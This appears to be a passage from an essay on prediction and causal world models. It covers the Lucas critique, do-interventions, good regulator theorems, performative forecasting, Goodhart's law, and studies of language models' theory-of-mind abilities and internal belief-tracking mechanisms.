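One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the finding that unemployment tends to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Many models implied that a government could keep output high for good by accepting more inflation. Lucas explained the pattern differently. A business sees at once what its own product sells for, but learns only later what has happened to prices in general. When its price rises more than it expected, it partly takes this as a sign that people want more of its product, and so it produces more. In numbers, suppose that

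output above normal (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose also that inflation has varied around 2% for years, so everyone expects 2%. Output is 1% below normal in years with 0% inflation, normal in years with 2%, and 1% above normal in years with 4%. A statistician who records only inflation and output will find a rule that fits these years perfectly: output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

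Now the government decides to hold inflation at 6%. The rule predicts that output will stay 2% above normal. This is right in the first year, while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, output returns to normal and the rule is wrong from then on.

The 0.5 may change too. In Lucas's model it depends on how much prices in general vary compared with the prices of particular goods. If prices in general become more erratic, businesses learn that a higher price for their own product probably just reflects a general rise in prices, and they respond to it less.

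Such errors can be large. Lucas examined estimates of how a tax credit for buying equipment affects investment. The estimates assumed that businesses would treat any credit as permanent, but a temporary credit gives them a reason to buy now rather than later. Using realistic interest and depreciation rates, he calculated that the effect could be about seven times the estimate for a credit that comes and goes every other year, and about 4.5 times the estimate for one available about one year in six.

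Lucas's remedy resembles belief-desire reasoning. He modelled what people expect and what they want, and assumed that they do what is best for them given both. On this view, people's aims and their way of forming expectations stay the same when policy changes, so a forecaster can work out how they will respond. But Lucas assumed that people's expectations match the true probabilities, which makes his remedy vulnerable to Stich's doubts about rationality. He also admitted that the remedy can't be used to forecast responses to a policy that people don't understand in advance.

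Purely statistical forecasters can respond by continually updating their models. Lucas noted that the economists who ran the big models already did this, ignoring data from before 1947 and adjusting an equation whenever it had been wrong in the same direction several times. He thought this explained why their short-term forecasts were good. But updating doesn't help a government that wants to know the effects of a policy before adopting it.

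How much the critique matters in a given case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists later looked for the shifts in behaviour it predicts and mostly blamed other causes for the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

### Observing and intervening

A prediction that works when we see something happen can fail when we make it happen. Suppose Anna usually cycles to the café. Her bicycle was gone from its rack on 40 of her 45 visits, and it was there on the five Saturdays she stayed at home. A neighbour who sees the empty rack can be almost certain that she is at the café, but taking the bicycle himself won't send her there.

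A causal model captures the difference. In a causal Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a probability that depends only on its direct causes. Here the arrow runs from Anna's going out to the missing bicycle:

P(goes, bicycle gone) = P(goes) × P(bicycle gone | goes)

Someone who removes the bicycle replaces the second factor and leaves the first alone. Researchers write this intervention as "do":

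- P(goes | bicycle gone) = 40/40 = 100%
- P(goes | do(bicycle gone)) = P(goes) = 90%

The second figure would be a little lower if she dislikes walking, which would add an arrow in the other direction.

The counts from the 50 Saturdays don't show whether Anna's café visits cause the bicycle to be missing or the other way round. A model in which the missing bicycle causes the visits fits the counts perfectly, but it implies that stealing the bicycle would make Anna certain to go. If future Saturdays are like the past ones, a predictor can use either model. Having the right one matters only if somebody might interfere with the bicycle. The broken leg in Meehl's example is also an intervention, because it stops Professor Glotz's trips without changing anything the actuarial table records.

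### The good regulator theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that anything that copes well with its surroundings must contain a model of them. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to a system to control an outcome, as a thermostat responds to a room. They called a regulator successful if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

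Their proof is short. Suppose that when the system is in a certain state, the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcome would be more predictable. So the best regulator produces only one outcome for each state of the system. If several responses lead to that outcome, it can always use the same one without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives a fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called this a model of the system. They concluded that to succeed as a regulator for survival, the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

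This is a much weaker result than the title suggests. A heater that kept the café at exactly 45°C in all weather would be a perfect regulator, because the definition measures only how predictable the outcome is, not how good it is. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that the proof assumes the regulator already has perfect information about the system's state. A regulator that merely copied that state as its response would count as a model, and even one that responded the same way in every state could count.

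Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator does need a model. It must receive information in two stages, and store as little as possible from the first while still making the best decision after the second. The second stage must also be able to present it with many different problems, so that it has to keep everything from the first stage that could affect any of its decisions. Suppose you write yourself a note on Friday about whether Anna will come, and on Saturday someone offers you a bet on it. If the bet is always at even odds, you only need to write down whether she will probably come. If the odds could be anything, you need to write down the probability, because a bet worth taking at 90% may not be worth taking at 80%.

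*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem in another way. It proves that if an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that are updated by its senses. This is similar to Dennett's intentional stance, but stated mathematically. The observer chooses the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, for example that the environment is somewhere within the range the agent can handle. So the result covers simple robots that seem to manage without any model, but we learn little from it about what is inside them.

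### Coping with every change

A stronger result appears in Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a forecast or a diagnosis, in an environment described by a causal Bayesian network. Their main assumptions are:

1. The decision doesn't affect the environment.
2. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
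3. The agent decides almost as well as possible after every "local" intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, and after every random mixture of these interventions. It knows which intervention has taken place.

They prove that, except in finely balanced special cases, someone who knows the agent's goal and sees its decisions after all these interventions can work out the causal network. The network is exact if the agent decides perfectly. If the agent makes small errors, the network has roughly proportional errors and may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can make good decisions after any such change.

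Anna's case shows how to extract the network. Suppose a forecaster says only "comes" or "stays", and wants to be right as often as possible. We want to know what it takes Anna's chance of coming to be if we make sure the text about the closure reaches her. The inverse-planning model put this at 0.12, so the forecaster should say "stays", but that answer alone doesn't reveal the number. So we offer it a mixture. With probability *q* we make sure she gets the text, and otherwise we carry her to the café ourselves. Her chance of being there is then

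0.12*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.88*q*

The forecaster should say "comes" when this is above 0.5 and "stays" when it is below. We vary *q* and find that the answer switches at about 0.568, which gives 1 − 0.5/0.568, or about 0.12. If we make sure she doesn't get the text, a similar test gives 0.90. The difference shows how much the text affects whether she comes, although the forecaster has never given a probability.

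One could object that the theorem almost assumes its conclusion, since an agent that is right after every intervention already answers many causal questions correctly. Richens and Everitt point out that the result is still surprising, because the agent makes only one kind of decision, yet its decisions also reveal how hidden variables affect one another. But the proof shows only that someone could extract this information from the agent's decisions. A table like Block's that stored the right forecast for every intervention would satisfy the theorem just as well as a program that reasoned about causes.

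The third assumption is also extremely demanding, because the agent has to cope with changes to every variable that affects the outcome, including ones it can't observe. Ordinary forecasters are rarely tested on any interventions, and even Centaur's success on a handful of new tasks falls far short of that standard. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes must still know some of the causal structure, but they don't prove it. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that a predictor needs causal information to the extent that it must remain accurate when circumstances change, and it may need none if they stay the same.

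### Achieving many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which fixed probabilities determine what each action leads to. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

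Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time, and we want to find out whether its behaviour reflects this figure. We give it ten pushes and a choice of two goals, which are to have the door open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Each goal starts with a different action, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen. The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so a perfect robot chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. We can infer from this switch that the door opens roughly 27% to 36% of the time, and goals with more pushes narrow the range.

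For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an extracted probability *P* is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If *P* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In an experiment with agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

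The theorem has two exceptions that matter for predicting people. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model, because it only has to know which action is best. And because the model's error can be large compared with a small probability, a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events. It could model Anna's ordinary weekends very well without representing burst pipes.

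This theorem is about agents that act, so it doesn't apply to a program that only makes forecasts. An agent that could steer people towards many long-term goals would need to predict what those people will do, but the proof requires full visibility, and people's beliefs and plans are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds without this requirement.

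### Whose variables the model uses

Neither theorem shows that a capable predictor must use human concepts. In both proofs, the researchers list the variables or states in advance, and the extracted model describes how those variables or states affect one another. The model we extracted from Anna's forecaster, for example, connects a text message to a visit and has no variable for belief.

Whether belief should be on the list depends on which changes the predictor has to handle. If texts are the only way to hear about closures, a direct link from text to visit is enough. If she could hear from many sources, a single variable for what she has heard would need fewer links, as with the intervening variables in the debate about chimpanzees. The theorems imply that a sufficiently robust predictor must have the information in such a network, but not that it must organise the information this way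 or that we would recognise its categories.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in a philosophical sense.

### Good directions from a bad map

A predictor can do very well in ordinary conditions without an accurate world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained language models on taxi routes through New York, written as sequences of turns. The models' directions were almost always valid.

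The researchers then checked whether the directions were consistent with a single map. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same next turns, and two routes that end at different corners should at some point allow different ones. The models often failed these tests. This can happen because a model can choose a legal next turn nearly every time without tracking exactly where it is.

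The inconsistency had little effect until the models had to take detours. According to Keyon Vafa, closing 1% of the streets reduced their accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a driver with an accurate map would have gone around the closures.

This result fits the theorems, which imply that a system without an accurate model must fail after some changes or at some goals. Someone who tested these models only on normal days would have wrongly concluded that they represented the city accurately.

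Other models may represent their subject better. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites studies which conclude that models trained on chess games track the board, but also one which found that an Othello-playing network's internal model was fragmented. It proposes testing such models on sequences designed to make them fail. It would be sensible to test predictors of people this way too. For Anna, this would mean testing many cases like version C.

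### Forecasts that change what they predict

People react to forecasts, and machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it affects the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose estimates of house values influence sale prices. A traffic forecast can also prevent the jam it predicts, if enough drivers hear it and avoid the road.

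In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had concluded that reliable public predictions about the economy were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. But as *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, provided that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

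Suppose Anna's café has 100 regulars, many of whom dislike crowds, and posts a forecast of Saturday's attendance on its website. If it forecasts *f* people, 90 − 0.5*f* will come. A forecast of 90 brings only 45 people and a forecast of 45 brings about 68, but a forecast of 60 brings exactly 60.

Such a point must exist whenever attendance changes continuously with the forecast. The café's attendance is always between 0 and 100, so a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 100 can't be too low. As the forecast rises smoothly from 0 to 100, it must equal the attendance at some point.

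Real attendance isn't continuous, because it is always a whole number of people. If the regulars have different tolerances for crowds, each small change in the forecast affects only one or two of them, and the best forecast will be off by about one person at most. If they all stay away as soon as the forecast passes 50, there may be no forecast that comes close. A single contrary agent is the extreme case, because when it changes its mind, the whole population does. This is one reason public forecasts are often easier to make about crowds than about individuals.

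Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow kind of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The café can find the right forecast without understanding why people react to it. If it posts a forecast of 90 the first week, and each week after that posts the previous week's attendance, it will get about 45, 68, 56, 62 and 59 people, approaching 60. This works because adding ten people to the forecast keeps only five away. If it kept more than ten away, the swings would grow. So a purely statistical predictor can sometimes adapt to its own influence by trial and error, but it has to publish wrong forecasts first, and people must keep reacting in the same way.

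### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them. Accuracy here is measured statistically over many forecasts, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about a single contrary agent. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. If savers withdraw their money only when they hear that a bank will fail, a forecast of failure and a forecast of survival could each come true, and a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast of survival.

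Scoring can even reward inaccurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the usual scoring rules encourage honesty on the assumption that predictions can't influence outcomes. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability *p* that Anna's café will survive the year, and the real chance is 0.3 + 0.5*p* because customers and lenders read the newspaper. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the newspaper publishes 1, the chance rises to 0.8 and the expected score improves to 0.20. The newspaper gets its best expected score by exaggerating, because that makes the outcome easier to predict.

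When a forecast helps people prevent what it predicts, the program's later forecasts can be misleading. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict an illness partly in order to prevent it. Suppose a program predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, doctors treat them all, and only ten become ill. If the program learns from these records without taking the treatment into account, it will predict a 10% risk for similar patients. Doctors may then stop treating them, and about 40 in every 100 will become ill. To avoid this, the program has to distinguish the risk with treatment from the risk without it, which is a causal distinction.

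### Gaming a score

People also react to predictions by changing the facts that a predictor uses. Suppose a lender finds that half of all borrowers have a budgeting app, and that 90% of them repay their loans, compared with 60% of those without it. The app has no effect on repayment, but careful people are more likely to install it. The lender announces that it will favour applicants with the app, and soon everyone has it. The repayment rate among app users falls to 75%, the average for all borrowers. The lender had only observed people who already used the app, so its figures did not show what would happen after an intervention that led others to install it.

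This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people try to score well on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the law as related to performative prediction but narrower. It also covers people's attempts to get a different decision by changing their data as little as possible.

A lender that knows what causes repayment can choose a score that is harder to game. If smaller loans are easier to repay, a score that favours them will still predict repayment when everyone knows the rule, because an applicant who borrows less to improve his score also becomes more likely to repay.

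People can't game a rule they haven't heard of. In the first weeks after the lender's announcement, having the app is still a good sign in applicants who don't know about the rule, but a poor one in those who installed the app because of it. The two groups look the same on the application form, so to tell them apart the lender has to find out what each applicant had heard.

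## Whether accurate predictors come to hold human-like concepts

Finding out what each loan applicant has heard means sorting people by what they know. A sufficiently accurate predictor might learn to do this without being told to. Language models are the best available test case, because their developers first train them to predict the next word of a text without supplying a concept of belief. The theorems about capable agents don't settle whether a predictor will organise information as people do, so researchers have to examine where the models' predictions fail and how the models work internally.

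### Early claims and failures

In a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch so that the models couldn't have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that such successes could be fragile. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the older model GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these mistakes came from poor knowledge of the physical world. The models did better when the text stated that people can see through a transparent bag. This supports Heal's point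 that predicting what a person will conclude about bags requires understanding bags.

Other failures are harder to explain away. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a test that uses computer-generated stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. But the test's designers had searched for stories that would make the models fail, so these figures don't show typical performance. Adults sometimes fail altered tasks too.

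### Coherence, abstractness and consistency

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that comparing a model's answers with people's is the wrong test. If a theory of mind really is a theory, it is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. It should then have three features, even if it differs from the human one:

- Coherence: it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict acts.
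- Abstractness: it makes matching predictions in situations that differ only on the surface.
- Consistency: if it infers a mental state from an act, it would also predict that act from that mental state.

They tested GPT-4o in November 2024. In their first setting, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The text states what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and the model gives a probability that he will open each one.

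A belief-desire model predicts that Jason will walk to the basket only if he thinks that the box contains nothing he likes and that the basket contains something he likes. This is true in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. He must dislike one fruit (two possibilities), believe that the box contains only that fruit (one) and believe that the basket contains some of the other (two). A rule that always predicts "he opens the box" therefore agrees with the belief-desire model in the other 23 cases, or 85%. GPT-4o's predictions still fitted the full model better than they fitted this rule or versions without beliefs or desires, so it did well on coherence.

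To test whether the model's concepts were abstract, Muchovej and colleagues moved the problem to a film festival. Film genres replace the fruit, and waiting replaces walking, with one film starting in five minutes and another in 90. Every case in one setting has a logical counterpart in the other, so the model's answers should match.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
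|---|---|
| The person's next act | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, given the act and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, given the act and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, given the act | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well.

The team tested consistency by using Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, to calculate from GPT-4o's own predictions which mental states it should infer from each act. Its actual inferences matched these poorly. It also fell short on a more lenient test, which only required it to predict the original act from the mental state it had inferred. For example, a model would fail this test if it inferred from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges and believes the box is full of them, but then predicted from that desire and belief that he would open the box.

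The result on abstractness is open to question because an 85-minute wait is a different burden from a 50-step walk, so even a good predictor might give somewhat different probabilities for the two. This objection doesn't apply to the consistency tests, which compared GPT-4o's predictions with one another within one setting.

### Naming a mental state and predicting the act

Models can also name a mental state correctly and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Like Anna in version A, she acts without knowing something the reader knows. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether it was reasonable for her to pay. Guessing would score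 50% on each question. The team has since added newer models.

| Model | Names the mental state | Predicts the act | Judges the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because they answered as if Mary knew about the mould. People make a similar mistake, called the curse of knowledge. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, because its reasoning assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the box.

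In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found an even wider gap in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which named the character's mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's act correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its score on acts to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues got a similar improvement, from 67.0% to 96.9%, by showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet its own earlier answer about what the character knew. The models could evidently use this information when they were given it. But a reminder also shows that the character's knowledge matters, which a forecaster normally has to notice without help.

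The near-perfect scores for naming probably exaggerate the gap. The main character is unaware in every SimpleToM story, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. The gap also depends on the testing method, because Gu and colleagues measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same Llama model. Even so, a 50-point gap is large.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, suggest that models may use what they represent about beliefs only when a text looks like a theory-of-mind test. The way people write may also contribute. A narrator who mentions mould usually does so because someone is about to find it, so a program trained on stories could learn to expect the discovery.

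By theory-theory's standard, a model that can identify Mary as unaware of the mould but predicts that she will report it has at most part of the concept of belief.

### Results for GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did much better on some other tests. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a version of an experiment on the curse of knowledge. A character leaves an object in a blue container, and someone moves it while she is away. Adults who know the new location tend to give a lower probability that she will look in the blue container than adults who don't. GPT-5 was almost always right and showed no such bias. GPT-4o was erratic, giving the blue container a probability of about 77% when the prompt gave the new location and only 43% when it didn't. GPT-5 therefore predicts the character better than people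 do, but to predict people's answers, it would have to reproduce a bias it didn't show.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to give someone a particular belief instead of describing what someone believes. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It could move people and objects between rooms but could not persuade anyone by talking. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, although people's results varied less between settings such as a hospital and a wedding.

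Most of the models were worse at producing a false belief than at answering questions about one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to produce one. GPT-5 showed no clear difference, which suggests that it can both use and report what it represents about beliefs. But the characters in these tasks only watch, so the models had to predict their beliefs but not their actions.

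Games test predictions of choices more directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a program played an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The program anticipated how the player would react. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, but 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and did better than the human players. However, its opponents were algorithms, and people may behave less regularly.

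The published SimpleToM scores stop at GPT-5, and companies have released much stronger models since. Nobody has shown whether the leading models of late 2026 are still better at naming mental states than at predicting behavior. I expect the gap to be narrower, given GPT-5's results on the other tests. But better reasoning may not be enough to predict real people, since Park's digital twins were still too rational in economic games when they ran on the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

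### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Researchers can look for belief concepts inside a model as well as in its answers. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers and updates that list in dozens of successive layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones.

One method is to train a probe, a simple formula for reading a particular fact from the numbers inside a model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and others, in which probes could separately read what a story's protagonist believed and what was actually true. When the researchers altered the numbers along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, even on tasks not used to train the probes. A later study of more models found clearer representations of belief in larger ones. But irrelevant changes in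 wording disturbed the representations of characters' beliefs, while those of the true situation stayed fairly stable.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of the mechanism in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model goes through roughly these steps:

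1. While reading, it labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance.
2. It stores the labels of the character and container together with the drink that belongs to them.
3. At the question, it uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label of the matching drink, "second".
4. It uses that label to look up the drink itself, "coffee".

To test this account, they ran the model on another story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the numbers at the last position of the prompt from this run into the run on the original story. Copying from a late layer changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because by then the model had already looked up the drink. Copying from a middle layer changed the answer to "beer". Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original one, so the label "first"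 must have been copied instead of a drink. It is hard to see why a model that had only memorised stories would do this.

If the text adds that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookup adds information about her actions to what the model attributes to him. Copying the model's internal numbers for this sentence from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changes the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This resembles the difference between versions B and C of Anna's story. The tests used only stories with two characters, and only those where the model already answered correctly.

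### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

The question about Carla's cup concerns a belief, but Sahin and colleagues also intervened on predictions of acts. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model has to predict where Alice will go to find it. The researchers paired such stories with others about a photograph taken before the truck moved, and with short programs that copy a list before changing the original. In each case, a belief, photograph or copy preserves an old value after the original has changed.

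In the model Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads responded to this mismatch in all three kinds of task. Heads in later layers then retrieved the answer. Sahin and colleagues measured the typical difference in activity between mismatched and matched cases and added it to 22 of the heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. The model shifted strongly towards the alternative answer wherever the signal came from:

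| Source of the added signal | Shift towards the alternative answer (logits) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Computer code | 15.6 |

Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a shift of 15.6 multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about six million. So a signal taken from computer code can change where the model predicts Alice will go. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. On questions about code, the belief signal had 36% of the effect of the code signal.

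Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found something similar in three smaller models. A flower might be red in reality but purple in a painting, in Alice's belief or in a memory of yesterday. The part of a model's activity that determined which colour it gave for one of these contexts also determined it for the others, and beliefs had no special status.

They also found that the colour a model reports and the colour it uses in further reasoning depend on separate parts of its activity. If the same is true of beliefs in larger models, it could help explain why a model's accuracy at naming an agent's belief can differ from its accuracy at predicting what the agent will do.

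Researchers can use such findings to correct a model's mistakes. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies separate attention heads for two belief states in small Pythia models. Adjusting these heads improved belief reasoning by 15.3% in the smallest model and 3.5% in the largest. A hint in the prompt improved it by at most 3.1%.

### Three readings of the evidence

The models may have learned the human concept of belief from human writing. The mechanism that Prakash and colleagues describe can combine different characters, containers and drinks, as a recombinable concept should. In another of Sahin's stories, Alice dyes her hair and either phones Jennifer to tell her or keeps it secret. The models can represent what Jennifer learns from the call, at least in simple stories, but a minimal theory of mind couldn't, because it tracks only where someone last encountered an object.

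However, people also connect beliefs to desires and acts, and GPT-4o was weakest at this. The mechanisms also differ. In people, a brain area called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, whereas Sahin and colleagues found no component in their models that was specific to beliefs.

This suggests that the models may instead have a broader concept that serves the same purpose. It might be something like "this record is out of date", and apply equally to Alice, a photograph and a copied list. I think this fits the evidence from inside the models best, but the contrast with people may be smaller than it looks. Deborah Zaitchik found in 1990 that preschoolers have trouble with outdated photographs as well as false beliefs. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that people handle beliefs, pictures and hypothetical situations with a single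 mental operation. Sahin and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed a belief-specific component.

The remaining possibility is that models rely on many narrow rules. This would explain why small changes to a task can make them fail, and why GPT-4o's predictions carried over poorly from fruit to films. It would also explain why models in SimpleToM predicted actions much better in stories about healthcare products than in most others.

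Some tests can't detect such rules. Anna is often right about what her brother believes, so a model can correctly answer a question about her view of him without representing that view. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) therefore separates questions that can be answered with a shortcut like this from those that can't. The experiments with copied labels and transferred signals are evidence against an extreme version of this reading, in which the models have a separate rule for every type of story. But the stories were all short and similar, so the models might still rely on fairly abstract templates.

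Each reading could be right about different situations. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model trained on random games of Othello passed tests for a coherent picture of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. Random games reach far more kinds of position, so the model has to learn how the game works in general. Fiction has many deceived characters and hidden objects, which may force a model to learn a general way of tracking what people know, but writers have less reason to describe a shopper who buys mouldy chips and never finds out.

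A better test would be to alter a model's representation of a belief while it plays a cooperative game such as Hanabi, in which success depends on what a partner knows, though no one asks the model about it. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, no one has done this. Even a clear result wouldn't show that every accurate predictor acquires the concept of belief, because these models learned from people who already had it. The models also needed several orders of magnitude more language than a child does to solve such tasks.

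### Concepts of experience

The concepts discussed so far are about what people think and want, but people also act on what they feel. Suppose Anna has a toothache this Saturday. Could a predictor that has never felt pain foresee what she will do and say about it?

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a relevant case in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that she learns something new when she leaves and first sees red, so the physical facts must leave something out. (He later gave up this argument.)

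Whatever Mary learns when she first sees red, she doesn't seem to need it for prediction. Like Dennett's Martians, she could work out from the physical facts that she will say "red", and even predict her own cry of surprise. Jackson thought at the time that the felt quality of an experience has no effect on the physical world. If so, not knowing that quality could never make a physical prediction wrong. Similarly, never having felt pain would make a scientist's predictions wrong only if pain affected behaviour in some way that the physics of the brain didn't capture.

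Real predictors know far less than Mary, and experience can be a shortcut for them. David Lewis replied to Jackson that Mary gains new abilities rather than new information. One of them is the ability to predict her own behaviour by imagining an experience, which is a form of mental simulation. In his example, someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily tell whether he would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Someone who has never tasted it could instead find out how many other people wanted more.

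People also say puzzling things about their experiences, for example that nobody who hasn't felt a certain pain can know what it is like. In 2018 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "meta-problem" to the task of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. Talking about consciousness is behaviour, so he expects that science can explain what people say about it through brain processes, without mentioning experience. Chalmers doesn't conclude that experience is an illusion, though some philosophers do.

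If he is right, a predictor could foresee Anna's remarks about her toothache with a purely functional concept of pain. This would be the concept of a state that injury or illness causes, and that makes people protect the sore place, look for relief and say that words can't describe it. The predictor wouldn't need the concept that people acquire by being in pain.

People born unable to feel pain give an idea of how well someone can judge pain in others without having felt it. In a 2006 study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, 12 such people judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. But when they watched films of injuries that didn't show the victim's reaction, their ratings of the pain were lower and more variable than other people's. Most people would probably judge those films by imagining the injury happening to themselves.

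Language models are trained on many descriptions of pain, so they should easily predict that Anna will avoid very hot coffee. Van Duijn and colleagues report that emotion concepts correspond to particular directions in a model's activity, and that altering activity along them changes the model's output. This is evidence of a functional concept, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything. Output saying the model is in pain wouldn't show this either, because the model could have learned to produce it from the descriptions of pain in its training data. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem.

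A predictor of this kind would have the most difficulty with an experience that nobody has described yet. If a new drug causes an unfamiliar kind of pain, the first patient will know straight away whether he would take a second dose, but the predictor may not be able to predict his choice until he says what it is.
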